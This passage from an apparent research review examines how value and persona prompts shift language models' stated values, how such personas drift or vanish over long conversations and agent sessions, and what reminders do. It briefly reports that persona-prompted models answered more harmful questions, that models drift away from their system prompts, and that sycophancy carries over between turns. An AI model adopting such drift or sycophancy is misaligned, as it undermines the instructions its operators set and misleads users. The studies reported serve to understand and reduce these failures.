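A value prompt's effect is too large and consistent to be noise. Hyland's team wrote two prompts for each of the ten values. For tradition, the forward prompt described the model as an individual who values tradition, and the reversed prompt described it as one who does not. The team compared both with a baseline prompt, "you are a neutral individual". Every forward prompt raised the targeted value above the baseline, and every reversed prompt lowered it below the baseline.

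They reported the differences as t-statistics. With 300 runs in each group, these convert to effect sizes as follows:

d ≈ t × √(2/300)

The forward prompts then had effects ranging from 1.6 standard deviations for tolerance (a part of universalism) to 12.7 for tradition. By comparison, the average effect was 0.37 in the most favourable recent meta-analysis of priming in people.

In a human experiment, the standard deviation mostly reflects how much people differ from one another. Here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it repeats a test. That variation is far smaller, and dividing by it gives a larger d, so the results do not show that models are up to thirty times as suggestible as people. Testing many models instead of one might not solve this, because *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the default values of advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised core.

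Another problem with the neutral baseline is that the "neutral individual" is evidently a persona too, and it lowers the model's stated concern for equality and justice. With no assigned persona, GPT-4o-mini already gave this concern the top rating in almost every run, so a universalism prompt had no room to raise it. The same prompt had a clear effect when compared with the "neutral individual".

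Results in scale points are easier to interpret. Zhang's team gave ten models dilemmas that set one value against another, such as a plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. Each model made a decision with no assigned stance, then argued as a stakeholder on each side. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed the value in question, from 1 to 6. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the persona favoured the value, lowest when the persona opposed it, and in between when there was no persona. Scores for the two personas differed by 2.46 points on average. A gap at least this large was to be expected, though, because the prompt asked the model to argue for a side.

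Zhang and colleagues also tested a true value prompt on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. It told the model to act as someone whose decisions were "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", then named and defined the value. The named value ranked first in all 20 cases. It had already been first in two of them, but hedonism in GPT-5.2 and power in Qwen3-Max both rose from tenth place.

Instructions of this kind may not be the most effective method. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of reordering the values of eight models: direct instruction, rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Scenarios worked best. Larger models' rankings were also much easier to change than smaller models'. We should expect this if value prompts work because models follow instructions and use context, since larger models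 are generally better at both.

### Does the wording matter?

Yehudai's team also replaced the full description of each value with just its name. The names still changed the answers, but the expected oppositions between values appeared less consistently. A word like "power" has many meanings, so the full description's sentence about status and control over people probably points the model to Schwartz's meaning.

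The Lancaster prompts complicate this explanation. Each consisted of the value's name and three descriptive words, many of which the researchers had picked automatically from a lexical database by similarity score. Some of the word choices were very odd. The hedonism prompt described someone "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", and the reversed power prompt used "weakness, knowledge, fairy". Yet both prompts moved their target value in the intended direction. A value's name, with or without "does not value", seems to be enough to move that value, and a good description seems to matter more for the other nine values.

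A badly worded description can still distort the model's ratings. The reversed achievement prompt included the words "incapable" and "stupid", and the model responded by giving almost every item one of the two lowest ratings, so achievement fell as intended but so did every other value. The security prompts shifted ratings in the intended direction from the neutral baseline, but some ratings were still on the wrong side of the human median. A model told that it did not value security rated personal security above that median, and a model told that it did value security rated societal security below it.

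Details of the setup also changed the scores, even without a value prompt. The baseline was GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 1 with gender-neutral items. Switching to GPT-3.5-Turbo significantly changed the scores on 14 of the 19 narrower values. Using feminine pronouns in the items changed eight, using masculine pronouns changed five, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 changed eight. Most of these changes were small compared with the effect of a value prompt. But anyone who wants a model to express a value at a precise level, such as slightly more caution than average, would have to recalibrate the prompt for every model and setting.

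### Is a value prompt a prime?

Value prompts have little in common with the priming procedures used on people, although researchers often describe them as priming. Yehudai's team, for example, labels the ordinary value-prompt condition "Priming Only". Because the procedures are so different, the failed replications in people are not a reason to distrust the results in models, nor are the results in models a reason to reconsider priming in people.

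*The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes priming as an influence "without conscious intent". The Cardiff students didn't know why they were memorising value words, and the words were no longer present when the behaviour of interest came up. A value prompt, by contrast, names the value, tells the model what to do with it, and stays in the context window while the model answers each question.

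The Lancaster questionnaire asks the model to rate how well each statement reflects the personality style "that has been given to you", so the model answers correctly by reporting its instructions. Much the same would happen if a psychologist told students, "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", left the sentence on the desk, and handed out a values questionnaire. Nearly all of them would rate power highly. No psychologist would report this as a discovery about priming or a change in the students' values, because the students would only have been following instructions.

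A closer comparison is with an actor playing a part, which explains most of the evidence fairly well. We would expect a competent actor to change at once, exaggerate, depend on the quality of the script, and fill in what the script leaves out. An actor playing a power-hungry character doesn't need to be told that the character is unlikely to put charity first. The circular pattern of scores is therefore compatible with acting. It shows that the model has learned how people's values fit together, but it could have learned this without holding any of those values.

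The comparison is imperfect because an actor has their own values offstage, whereas the model's default persona is also a trained character, so it isn't obvious that anything in the model corresponds to the person behind the role. But the comparison depends only on the difference between a default persona that training has built into the weights and one that a sentence has just requested.

### Cues without instructions

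A defender of the priming label could argue that instructions and cues are not sharply distinct. Some text influences a model without asking it to do anything, and if such text worked as well as a value prompt, the instruction might not be what causes the shift. Yehudai's team has relevant evidence from a condition in which models saw a completed questionnaire instead of a value prompt. The table gives each model's average agreement with human patterns of values and behaviour, where 100 would be a perfect correlation.

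| Model | Value prompt | Completed questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.9 | 18.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Average | 59.0 | 41.5 | 55.6 |

The average of 41.5 is not representative of any of these models. Three gained little from the completed questionnaire, while the other four did almost as well with it as with the value prompt, or slightly better. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of implicit information. Qwen3-235B does not fit this explanation, since it is the largest of the seven and had the highest agreement in their main behaviour tests, but has the lowest score here.

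So at least some models don't need an explicit instruction to change the values they state. But a completed questionnaire is an obvious cue. Its forty ratings all point to the same character, and they are still in the context when the next test begins. It is like giving a student a form already filled in under their name and asking them to continue. The four successful models had to infer a character from the ratings and apply it to different questions, which goes beyond copying. This is still closer to playing a role than to being influenced by a word in a memory test.

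Studies of subtler cues suggest that models have something like priming. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) tested repetition priming, in which earlier exposure to a word affects how a model processes it later. The effect was strong in all seven base models (models without post-training), whose scores rose by 2.11 to 4.12 points after repeated exposure. In models trained to follow instructions, scores rose by only 0.61 to 1.85 points, and the effect shrank as more text came between the exposure and the test. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) cites evidence that related words prime language models at least as much as they prime people. But priming that affects how a model processes words may not affect its values, and the same is true of people.

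Incidental context can also affect stated values. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play characters, changed the topic of the conversation that came before a values questionnaire, and measured how well the characters kept their priorities. Some models were less stable after a change of topic than a group of 20-year-olds had been over eight years. The comparison favours the models, since growing up is a much bigger disruption than a new topic. Newer models may be more stable. Still, a conversation topic is a much better analogue of a prime than a value prompt is, because it contains no instruction.

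*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The prompts either told the model which country the user came from or asked it to answer as a person from that country. Mentioning the user's country often changed the answers substantially, though not always toward what people there say. A model might reasonably treat the user's country as a hint to adapt, so mentioning it falls between an incidental cue and an instruction.

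A prompt's effect on stated values depends on its content, whether or not it is written as an instruction. In *Encoding Values*, prompts that set out a moral outlook brought the responses of four models closer to that outlook, while placebo prompts did not.

The results on topics and countries are comparable to the research on priming in people, and they deserve the same suspicion until other teams have repeated them. The immediate effect of value prompts doesn't need that suspicion, because several teams have already found it with different models and wordings, but it is still unclear what the effect means.

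### What a large shift is evidence of

At minimum, a large shift shows that the model has a workable concept of the value and will express it on request. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a psychologist who wants simulated respondents with varied outlooks may only need their answers to relate to one another the way people's answers do.

A shift in questionnaire answers is weaker evidence about the model's priorities in general, because many questionnaire items make it obvious which value they are about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrote items to contain fewer such clues, and models answered less consistently. It also compared questionnaire answers with how likely the models were to generate text expressing each value, and found different profiles. Personas defined by demographic traits shifted the questionnaire answers as one would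 expect for people with those traits, but did not shift the generation probabilities in any coherent direction. Those personas were not value prompts, so the result may not carry over to value prompts, but it shows that a prompt can produce a sensible shift on a questionnaire without a matching shift in what the model is likely to write.

Zhang's team reports another gap, between expressing a value and endorsing it. When they invited their ten models to speak favourably about power and conformity, the responses were very slightly negative on average (−0.06 and −0.11, on a scale from −2 to 2). Yet a value prompt had made power the top-ranked value in both of the models they tried it on. They conclude that a model can act in line with a value it does not endorse. The evidence does not quite support this, because the models had no value prompt when they gave their opinions of power, so the low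 scores may only reflect the default persona. To show that a model does not endorse a prompted value, the team would have to give it the power prompt and then ask it, in the same conversation, whether power is worth wanting. Even then, a model that stayed in its prompted role would say yes whether or not it endorsed power.

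## Does the shift last through a long conversation?

A prompted character usually weakens during a long conversation, even though the prompt stays in the context window. How quickly it weakens depends on the model, the subject of the conversation and, perhaps most of all, how researchers measure it. Most of the evidence concerns assigned personas, formatting rules or the model's default persona. *Stick to your Role!* scored Schwartz values, but in models playing whole characters, so any conclusion about value prompts involves some extrapolation.

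### Drift within eight rounds

The best-known early demonstration comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". They then went back to each round, replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question, and scored the answer from 0 to 1 with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. Many later studies use another language model as the judge, which is less reliable. But the 100 system prompts covered things like languages, answer formats, facts to remember and simple characters, so the experiment measured how well chatbots keep following instructions in general.

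In 200 conversations with another chatbot, Llama-2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5 did better, though its score still dropped by 10 percent. The Llama chatbot also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it could only have inferred from that chatbot's messages, much as some models can infer a set of values from a completed questionnaire. Drift also occurred when the other chatbot had no system prompt, so a competing instruction can't fully explain it.

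### Does the prompt lose the model's attention?

Li and colleagues suggested that attention decay is the cause. Before a model produces a token, components called attention heads each assign a weight to every earlier token. A head's weights add up to 1 and control how much information it takes from each token. Its attention to the system prompt is the sum of its weights on the prompt's tokens, written π.

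Suppose the system prompt is 200 tokens long. It makes up 20 percent of a 1,000-token context but only 1 percent of a 20,000-token one. If a head spread its weight evenly over t tokens, attention to the prompt would shrink at the same rate:

π = 200 / t

Real attention heads don't spread their weight evenly. If a head gave each of the prompt's 200 tokens 50 times as much weight as any other token, the prompt would get 10,000 / (10,000 + 800), or about 93 percent of the head's weight, in the short context. In the long one, it would get 10,000 / (10,000 + 19,800), or about 34 percent, even though it was only a hundredth of the text.

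Even knowing the true share wouldn't tell us how much influence the prompt has. A model has many attention heads, and a few of them may be enough to carry an instruction. Some instructions also need to affect only the start of a reply. For example, once the model has written a few words in French, those words make more French likely.

Li's team tracked one attention head of Llama-2-7B over 12 conversations. Its attention to the prompt stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply between one turn and the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all the text, the prompt's share would have declined smoothly, whoever was writing. The team explains the pattern with a simplified mathematical model in which a chatbot's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal space, while a user's words add new directions. On this account, the prompt loses attention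 mainly because the user keeps adding text.

This shows only that attention decay and drift occur together, as the team acknowledges. They also measured the two in different models, and the drift results came from the 70B chat model. For a better test, the team changed the attention and measured the effect on drift. Their method, split-softmax, replaces π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1 percent becomes 10 percent. The chatbot then followed its system prompt more consistently, although stronger settings lowered its scores on a general knowledge test.

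So attention to the prompt affects how closely a model follows it. But boosting attention could strengthen a prompt no matter what had weakened it, so the experiment doesn't show that attention decay was the cause. If the length of the context were the main problem, any long text should produce roughly the same drift, and later experiments contradict that.

### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. System prompts assigned the models eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Some character descriptions mention values (Blair Waldorf has a "desire for power and social status"), but the researchers measured how well the models played the characters.

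They used two kinds of conversation. In one, an interviewer asked the character about childhood, hobbies and the meaning of life. In the other, the user made everyday requests taken from real chats, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. The team cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and added test questions at each cut, so the tests never became part of the conversation. They also ran everything without a persona to get a baseline for each stage.

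With everyday requests, the models were significantly less in character by about round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, they became significantly less in character only in the final rounds. The difference remained when the team compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so length alone doesn't explain it.

A likelier explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies, which sound like a vampire after fifty interview answers but like an ordinary assistant after fifty recipes and travel plans. If so, drift compounds, because each reply that is slightly out of character gives the model another one to imitate.

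However, part of the difference may come from the scoring. A judge model rated how well each reply fitted the character, and a shortbread recipe offers less opportunity to sound like a vampire than a question about childhood does. When the team asked about the character's background and expertise at each point where they cut the conversation, the answers got worse in both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them. The two kinds did differ on personality tests, where, after everyday requests, the models' answers had moved closer to those of the same model without a persona.

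The models generally returned to their default persona. By the last round, 41 percent fewer word patterns distinguished a model with an assigned persona from one without. Models with personas were also more likely to answer harmful questions at first, but this effect faded along with the persona. Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

This matters for the household-budget assistant whose system prompt says that it greatly values security. Forty messages about rent and groceries are much more like everyday requests than like an interview. But security is relevant to a budget, whereas a vampire persona isn't relevant to shortbread. If the assistant recommends savings and insurance early on, those replies may help sustain the value.

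### Do characters keep their values when the topic changes?

The topic-change experiment in *Stick to your Role!* measured two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is whether one character keeps its own values in the same order. Rank-order stability is whether characters keep their positions relative to one another. If rank order is stable, a nurse character that rates benevolence higher than a banker character does after a chat about chess will still do so after a chat about history.

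Models playing characters had low rank-order stability, and it fell further as conversations got longer. The Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen families were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi. These models are now several generations old, so the exact ranking is mostly of historical interest. But the result shows that a model's questionnaire answers about values can drift during a conversation, and that a character can lose its distinctive priorities without anyone arguing against them.

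### Reminders

If a prompt weakens because other text has accumulated after it, repeating the prompt should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 54.

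Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The student had lost most of the symptoms after 14 replies, although the system prompt still described them.

Some reminders repeated the whole persona prompt, while others only told the model, in two sentences, to remember its persona. The model received them either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved a set distance from its starting point. In a further condition, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour, then wrote a short instruction about what to correct.

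| Content of the reminder | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | None | 7.6 | None |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona prompt | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona prompt | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

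The percentages describe the decline after the eighth turn, when reminders could first have an effect. The students had already lost some of their symptoms by then, so the final score was well below the starting score even when the later decline was reduced by 87 percent.

Giving reminders only after drift appeared had no overall advantage over giving them on a fixed schedule. A system that waits for drift can't respond until the model has already fallen out of character. Models that received general reminders this way also typically got more of them, four or five compared with three on the fixed schedule.

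The result for specific instructions is less impressive than it looks because the model that wrote them could see the student's rating on each of the 18 items, and the judges then used the same items to measure success. The instructions may have improved the character as a whole, or mainly the behaviours on the list. Leins and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory and say that the method's components need separate tests.

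On the fixed schedules, reminders worked briefly. Scores changed by less than a point on average over stretches with a reminder, and fell by about five points over stretches without one. But the software deleted each reminder after the model's next reply. Leaving reminders in the context might make the effect last longer, though it would also make the context longer.

### A persona that held for ten turns

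*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The paper is mainly about whether a persona changes unrelated choices, but it also tests eight models in longer conversations. The system prompt described a person with a taste for risk, and each model then answered seven shopping questions unrelated to risk. At turns 1, 5 and 10, the researchers branched off from the conversation and asked the model to make choices, some involving risk.

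Across the eight models, the persona's intended effect on risky choices at turn 10 was between 0.90 and 1.05 times its size at turn 1. On five of them, it was exactly the same size.

This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because the two measurements used different prompts. The turn-1 figure came from the plain persona prompt, but the prompt used for the turn-10 figure added an instruction that the taste for risk applied only to decisions about risk or money. That instruction might have strengthened the persona on those decisions. Each model also gave only 20 answers at each point, from two risk questions in each of ten conversations, so a single answer could move the ratio by about 0.05.

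The persona's unintended effects allow a cleaner comparison, because the researchers measured them with the plain prompt at every point. The taste for risk also made models choose showier phone wallpapers and ringtones. This effect was still present at turn 10 on all eight models. It was at least 86 percent as large as at the start on seven of them, and had halved on Nemotron-3-Super. So the plain prompt was clearly still influencing most of the models.

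### Why do the results disagree?

The four studies differ in almost every respect, which makes their results hard to combine.

| Study | What the prompt set | What filled the conversation | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Instructions of many kinds | Chat with a copy of the same model | 8 rounds | 10% drop for GPT-3.5, more for Llama 2 |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Fictional characters | Interviews or everyday requests | Over 100 rounds | Loss from about round 7 with everyday requests |
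| Leins and colleagues | A student with ADHD | Chat about a school day | 28 turns | Symptom score fell by about 70% |
| Ren and colleagues | A taste for risk | Shopping questions | 10 turns | Little or no loss on most models |

Newer models are probably better at following instructions from early in a conversation, and larger models drifted less in Luz de Araujo's experiment. But differences between models can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Leins's team and Ren's team both tested GPT-5.5 and still got nearly opposite results on average.

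The type of measurement matters more. Ren's team asked the model to choose between a risky option and a safe one, which practically reminds the model of the relevant line of the prompt. Leins's judges looked for symptoms that the student showed without being asked. To score well, the model had to bring up its own distraction in a conversation that had moved on to homework. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues that found this difference directly. Models kept giving answers that fitted their persona when researchers questioned them about it, but the persona faded from their spontaneous behaviour.

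If value prompts work the same way, a values questionnaire would be a poor test of whether the shift lasts, because each question sends the model back to its instructions. Researchers would have to look at the budget assistant's advice instead, preferably in conversations where the user never mentions safety or risk.

The conversations also differed in content. Seven shopping questions add little text and no strong competing character, while a hundred everyday requests add a lot of ordinary assistant writing. A friendly chat encourages the model to be agreeable and attentive, the opposite of how the student with ADHD was supposed to behave.

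How far the prompt takes the model from its default persona also matters. Leins's team left out mild ADHD and models with no assigned symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in both cases. A character close to the default has little room to drift back towards it. By the same reasoning, a benevolence prompt should look durable in most models, partly because the default persona is already kind. Experiments on values the model would have expressed anyway can't show that value prompts last. A prompt for power or hedonism would be a harder test.

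### Long coding sessions and the default persona

The default persona can drift too. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CONTEXTECHO*, using 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, donated by 29 people. Coding agents read files, run commands and edit programs for hours, so their contexts become far longer than an ordinary chat. The researchers examined whether a model still sounds like the assistant its developer trained. They measured the default persona's style, so their results are not direct evidence about prompted values.

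The researchers copied a session at various points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded it. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh conversation, but after a long session it might choose Python and praise its instant feedback. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for an answer that fully matched the usual assistant style.

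A long context might change a model's style whatever it contained. To control for this, the team replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into the same number of turns. They then calculated

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 points compared with filler of the same length, so context length can't account for these gaps. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the style about as much as the real session did. The effect therefore seems to come from agentic work in general rather than the history of a particular project.

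The figure of 17 out of 23 comes from only one session and five questions about the model as a programmer. Claude wrote all the model's replies in that session, so models from other companies were shown Claude's replies as their own. Their drift may largely have been imitation of Claude's manner.

Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points. Repeating the scoring with five judge models gave a positive gap with some judges and a negative one with others. The judges' rankings of which models drifted more were more consistent. A later extension found a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, so newer models are not reliably more stable. There is good evidence that some models change their style in long sessions, but much weaker evidence about how large the typical change is.

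The gap was already present a tenth of the way through the session and then shrank slightly. If attention to the original instructions were slowly running out, the gap should have widened. In the early part of one session, examined more closely, some models shifted almost at once and others after tens of steps. This looks more like models adopting the style of the surrounding text than gradually losing track of their instructions.

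Summarizing earlier parts of the conversation didn't undo the shift. When a session outgrows the context window, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the range the team had decided in advance to treat as no real change. Separately, a summary may leave out an instruction altogether.

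A short reminder did restore the usual style. The team inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer with a one-line command. Scores then rose almost to the maximum on nearly every model, and the effect didn't wear off during the test. The effect of Leins's reminders had faded much faster, but those reminders disappeared from the context after one reply, whereas this one stayed.

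However, the judge gave high marks to answers that disclaimed preferences, and the reminder told the model to disclaim them, so higher scores were to be expected. The scores also rose on models that had barely drifted. On a separate test of whether models kept to a required output format, an exchange with the same structure but nothing about the persona worked as well as the reminder. Ding and colleagues therefore regard the reminder as a general way to reset a model's style. It shows how easily recent text can override the effect of thousands of earlier steps. This is useful to developers, but a user's recent text can presumably override a value prompt in the same way.

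### What happens when models talk to each other?

When two models talk to each other, no person is there to bring them back to a task. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where such conversations end up. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, using system prompts to tell one participant to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Each debate paired a model with either a copy of itself or a different model.

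The researchers converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, the replies began similar and gradually separated into regions typical of each model. They also separated when the prompts assigned no side, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

One of the paper's measures is less convincing. It is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. The paper treats any ratio above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the ratio is always above 1 because the distance between two groups includes the spread within both. Two groups that overlapped completely and had the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models listed scored below 2, so their regions may overlap a good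 deal. Gemini Flash, at 4.08, is the clearest case of a separate region.

When different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which began to comment on the debate itself, as Haiku tends to do. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Similarly, a chatbot in Li's experiment gradually took on its partner's instructions. A developer who gives two agents different values therefore can't assume that each will keep its own, although these measurements don't separate values from style.

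The most extreme example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping recount that in at least 90 percent of conversations between two copies, the copies moved, without being prompted to, from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's habits, so a small tendency grows over many turns. This behavior suggests that a long conversation can drift well past the polite default persona, towards habits that are barely visible in a short exchange.

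Some of the drift between models may have a simpler cause. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied conversations in which one model played a client with a persona and another responded. Over time, one model could start to echo the other's language and point of view. Luo and Laban suspected that the models were losing track of who had said what because both were given the same transcript, so they relabelled the history for each model, marking its own messages as "self" and the other's as "partner".

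They tested the change on 50 personas, with three conversations each. At intervals, they asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations and compared the answers with those it gave before the conversation began. The new labels reduced drift in all three models they tried. The largest improvement was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions (d = −0.75), and human checkers found no echoing. The persona prompt and the weights stayed the same, so at least part of the original drift came from how the software presented the conversation.

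## What remains after the prompt is removed?

Nothing of the prompt's effect remains in a new conversation with no stored memory, unless a developer has trained that effect into the weights. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous only because software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

A developer therefore removes a value prompt by leaving it out of the next request, which can happen by accident. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state*, a developer message in the first input stays in the history, but top-level instructions apply only to the request that supplies them. OpenAI's *Create a model response* notes that this makes system messages easy to swap. But if the developer of the household-budget assistant puts "you greatly value security" in the instructions of the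 first request and never repeats it, the assistant has no value prompt from the second message on. Its first reply is still in context, though, and may preserve some of the shift.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

An accident of this kind happened in February 2026 to Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user over Discord. A scheduler also sent it automated "heartbeat" messages to keep it checking for things to do. When the user sent an ordinary greeting after a series of heartbeats, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied having direct access to Discord.

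Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reconstructed the incident from a backup and traced the cause to the source code. The software added Paul's persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. The first hypothesis had been that repeated automated exchanges crowded out the persona, but 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including a word-for-word replay of the incident, produced no failures.

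Fraile Navarro tested this fault in an experiment. Some sessions received the persona on every turn and others only on the first. After 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, the agent received the user's original greeting. A session counted as a failure if the agent answered with the code meant for acknowledging heartbeats, didn't recognise that the user was talking to it on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else.

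| Persona in the system prompt | Heartbeats | Sessions with any failure | Sessions that treated Paul as someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the persona prompt, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and one heartbeat was about as harmful as fifteen, which is hard to reconcile with gradual erosion. The number of heartbeats did affect how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half the agents replied with only the acknowledgement code. After fifteen, none did, and they were more likely to explain that the message was for Paul.

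However, removing the prompt didn't always end the persona. A follow-up replaced the heartbeats with a conversation with a person, full of material about Paul. After the persona prompt was removed, the agent still did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Restoring the prompt also prevented the agent from treating Paul as someone else in 10 of 10 sessions. In five sessions where the prompt was removed and then restored, the agent went back to speaking as Paul every time.

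The difference between a human conversation and a heartbeat resembles the one Luz de Araujo's team found between interviews and everyday requests. A conversation about Paul gives the model a character to continue, while a heartbeat gives it almost nothing to work with. But heartbeats are also automated, and Fraile Navarro concedes that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of automation from the effect of lacking personal content.

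The removed text also included the heartbeat instructions and information about the chat channel, so some failures to recognise the user may have little to do with identity. The model still had a long system prompt from the underlying software, whose assistant is called Claude, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when removal leaves it with no other instructions.

### Represented and enacted personas

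In the original incident, the user objected that they were reading the agent's messages on Discord, and the agent seemed to become Paul again. The same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. One agent that didn't recover took the objection to be part of a conversation between the user and Paul.

Even the recoveries were mostly superficial. Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept their persona prompt. The agents with the prompt typically said they were Paul and mentioned Claude as the model underneath. Most of those without it said they were Claude, and a few added that "Paul" was the bot's name. Fraile Navarro devised this scoring method after coders disagreed about answers that contained both names, but the original scoring rules gave nearly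 the same result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

Fraile Navarro distinguishes between represented and enacted personas. A persona is represented when the context contains enough information for the model to describe it, and enacted when the model uses "I" for that persona and speaks from its position. A model can still describe a persona in detail after it has stopped speaking as that persona.

The distinction also weakens the 20 out of 20 result. That follow-up counted visible failures, and the direct question about identity came only in later follow-ups. In one of those, where the user's greeting left out the name Paul, none of the ten agents visibly failed, but all ten said they were Claude when asked. Some of the agents that seemed to keep the persona after a human conversation might also have said they were Claude if asked.

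Similarly, after losing its value prompt, the budget assistant might correctly report that it had been recommending caution, and then recommend something risky. Fraile Navarro's results don't show that this happens, because they concern the identity of one persona on one model, in one software setup. An assistant with only a value prompt may have no separate name to lose. Paul and Claude may also share most of their values, so an agent could lose the name Paul and still give the same advice.

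Three months later, other users of the agent software, OpenClaw, independently reported the same fault that had affected Paul. OpenClaw's developers changed the default so that the software sends the persona with every turn.

### How much do earlier replies matter?

A model's own replies can influence its later ones even when no persona is involved. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested this with questions about videos. Deleting the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages raised later accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Wrong earlier replies also biased later answers. But the earlier replies accounted for only part of the accuracy that models lost by answering in a conversation instead of a single turn.

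Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked whether a behaviour that appears in one reply is more likely to appear in the next. They studied refusal, sycophancy (going along with the user) and hallucination (which here included any wrong answer), using three models and two datasets for each behaviour. For refusal, their first measure is

carry-over score = P(refuses, given that it just refused) + P(answers, given that it just answered)

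If the previous reply makes no difference, the score is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70 percent of requests regardless of the previous reply scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A model that never changed its behaviour would score 2.

For the second measure, the team averaged a model's activations at the start of replies that showed the behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and calculated the angle between the two averages. A larger angle means the model represents the two cases more differently.

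| Behaviour | Carry-over score in each dataset | Angle, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 34° to 67° |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 15° to 28° |
| Hallucination | 1.13 and 1.12 | 6° to 14° |

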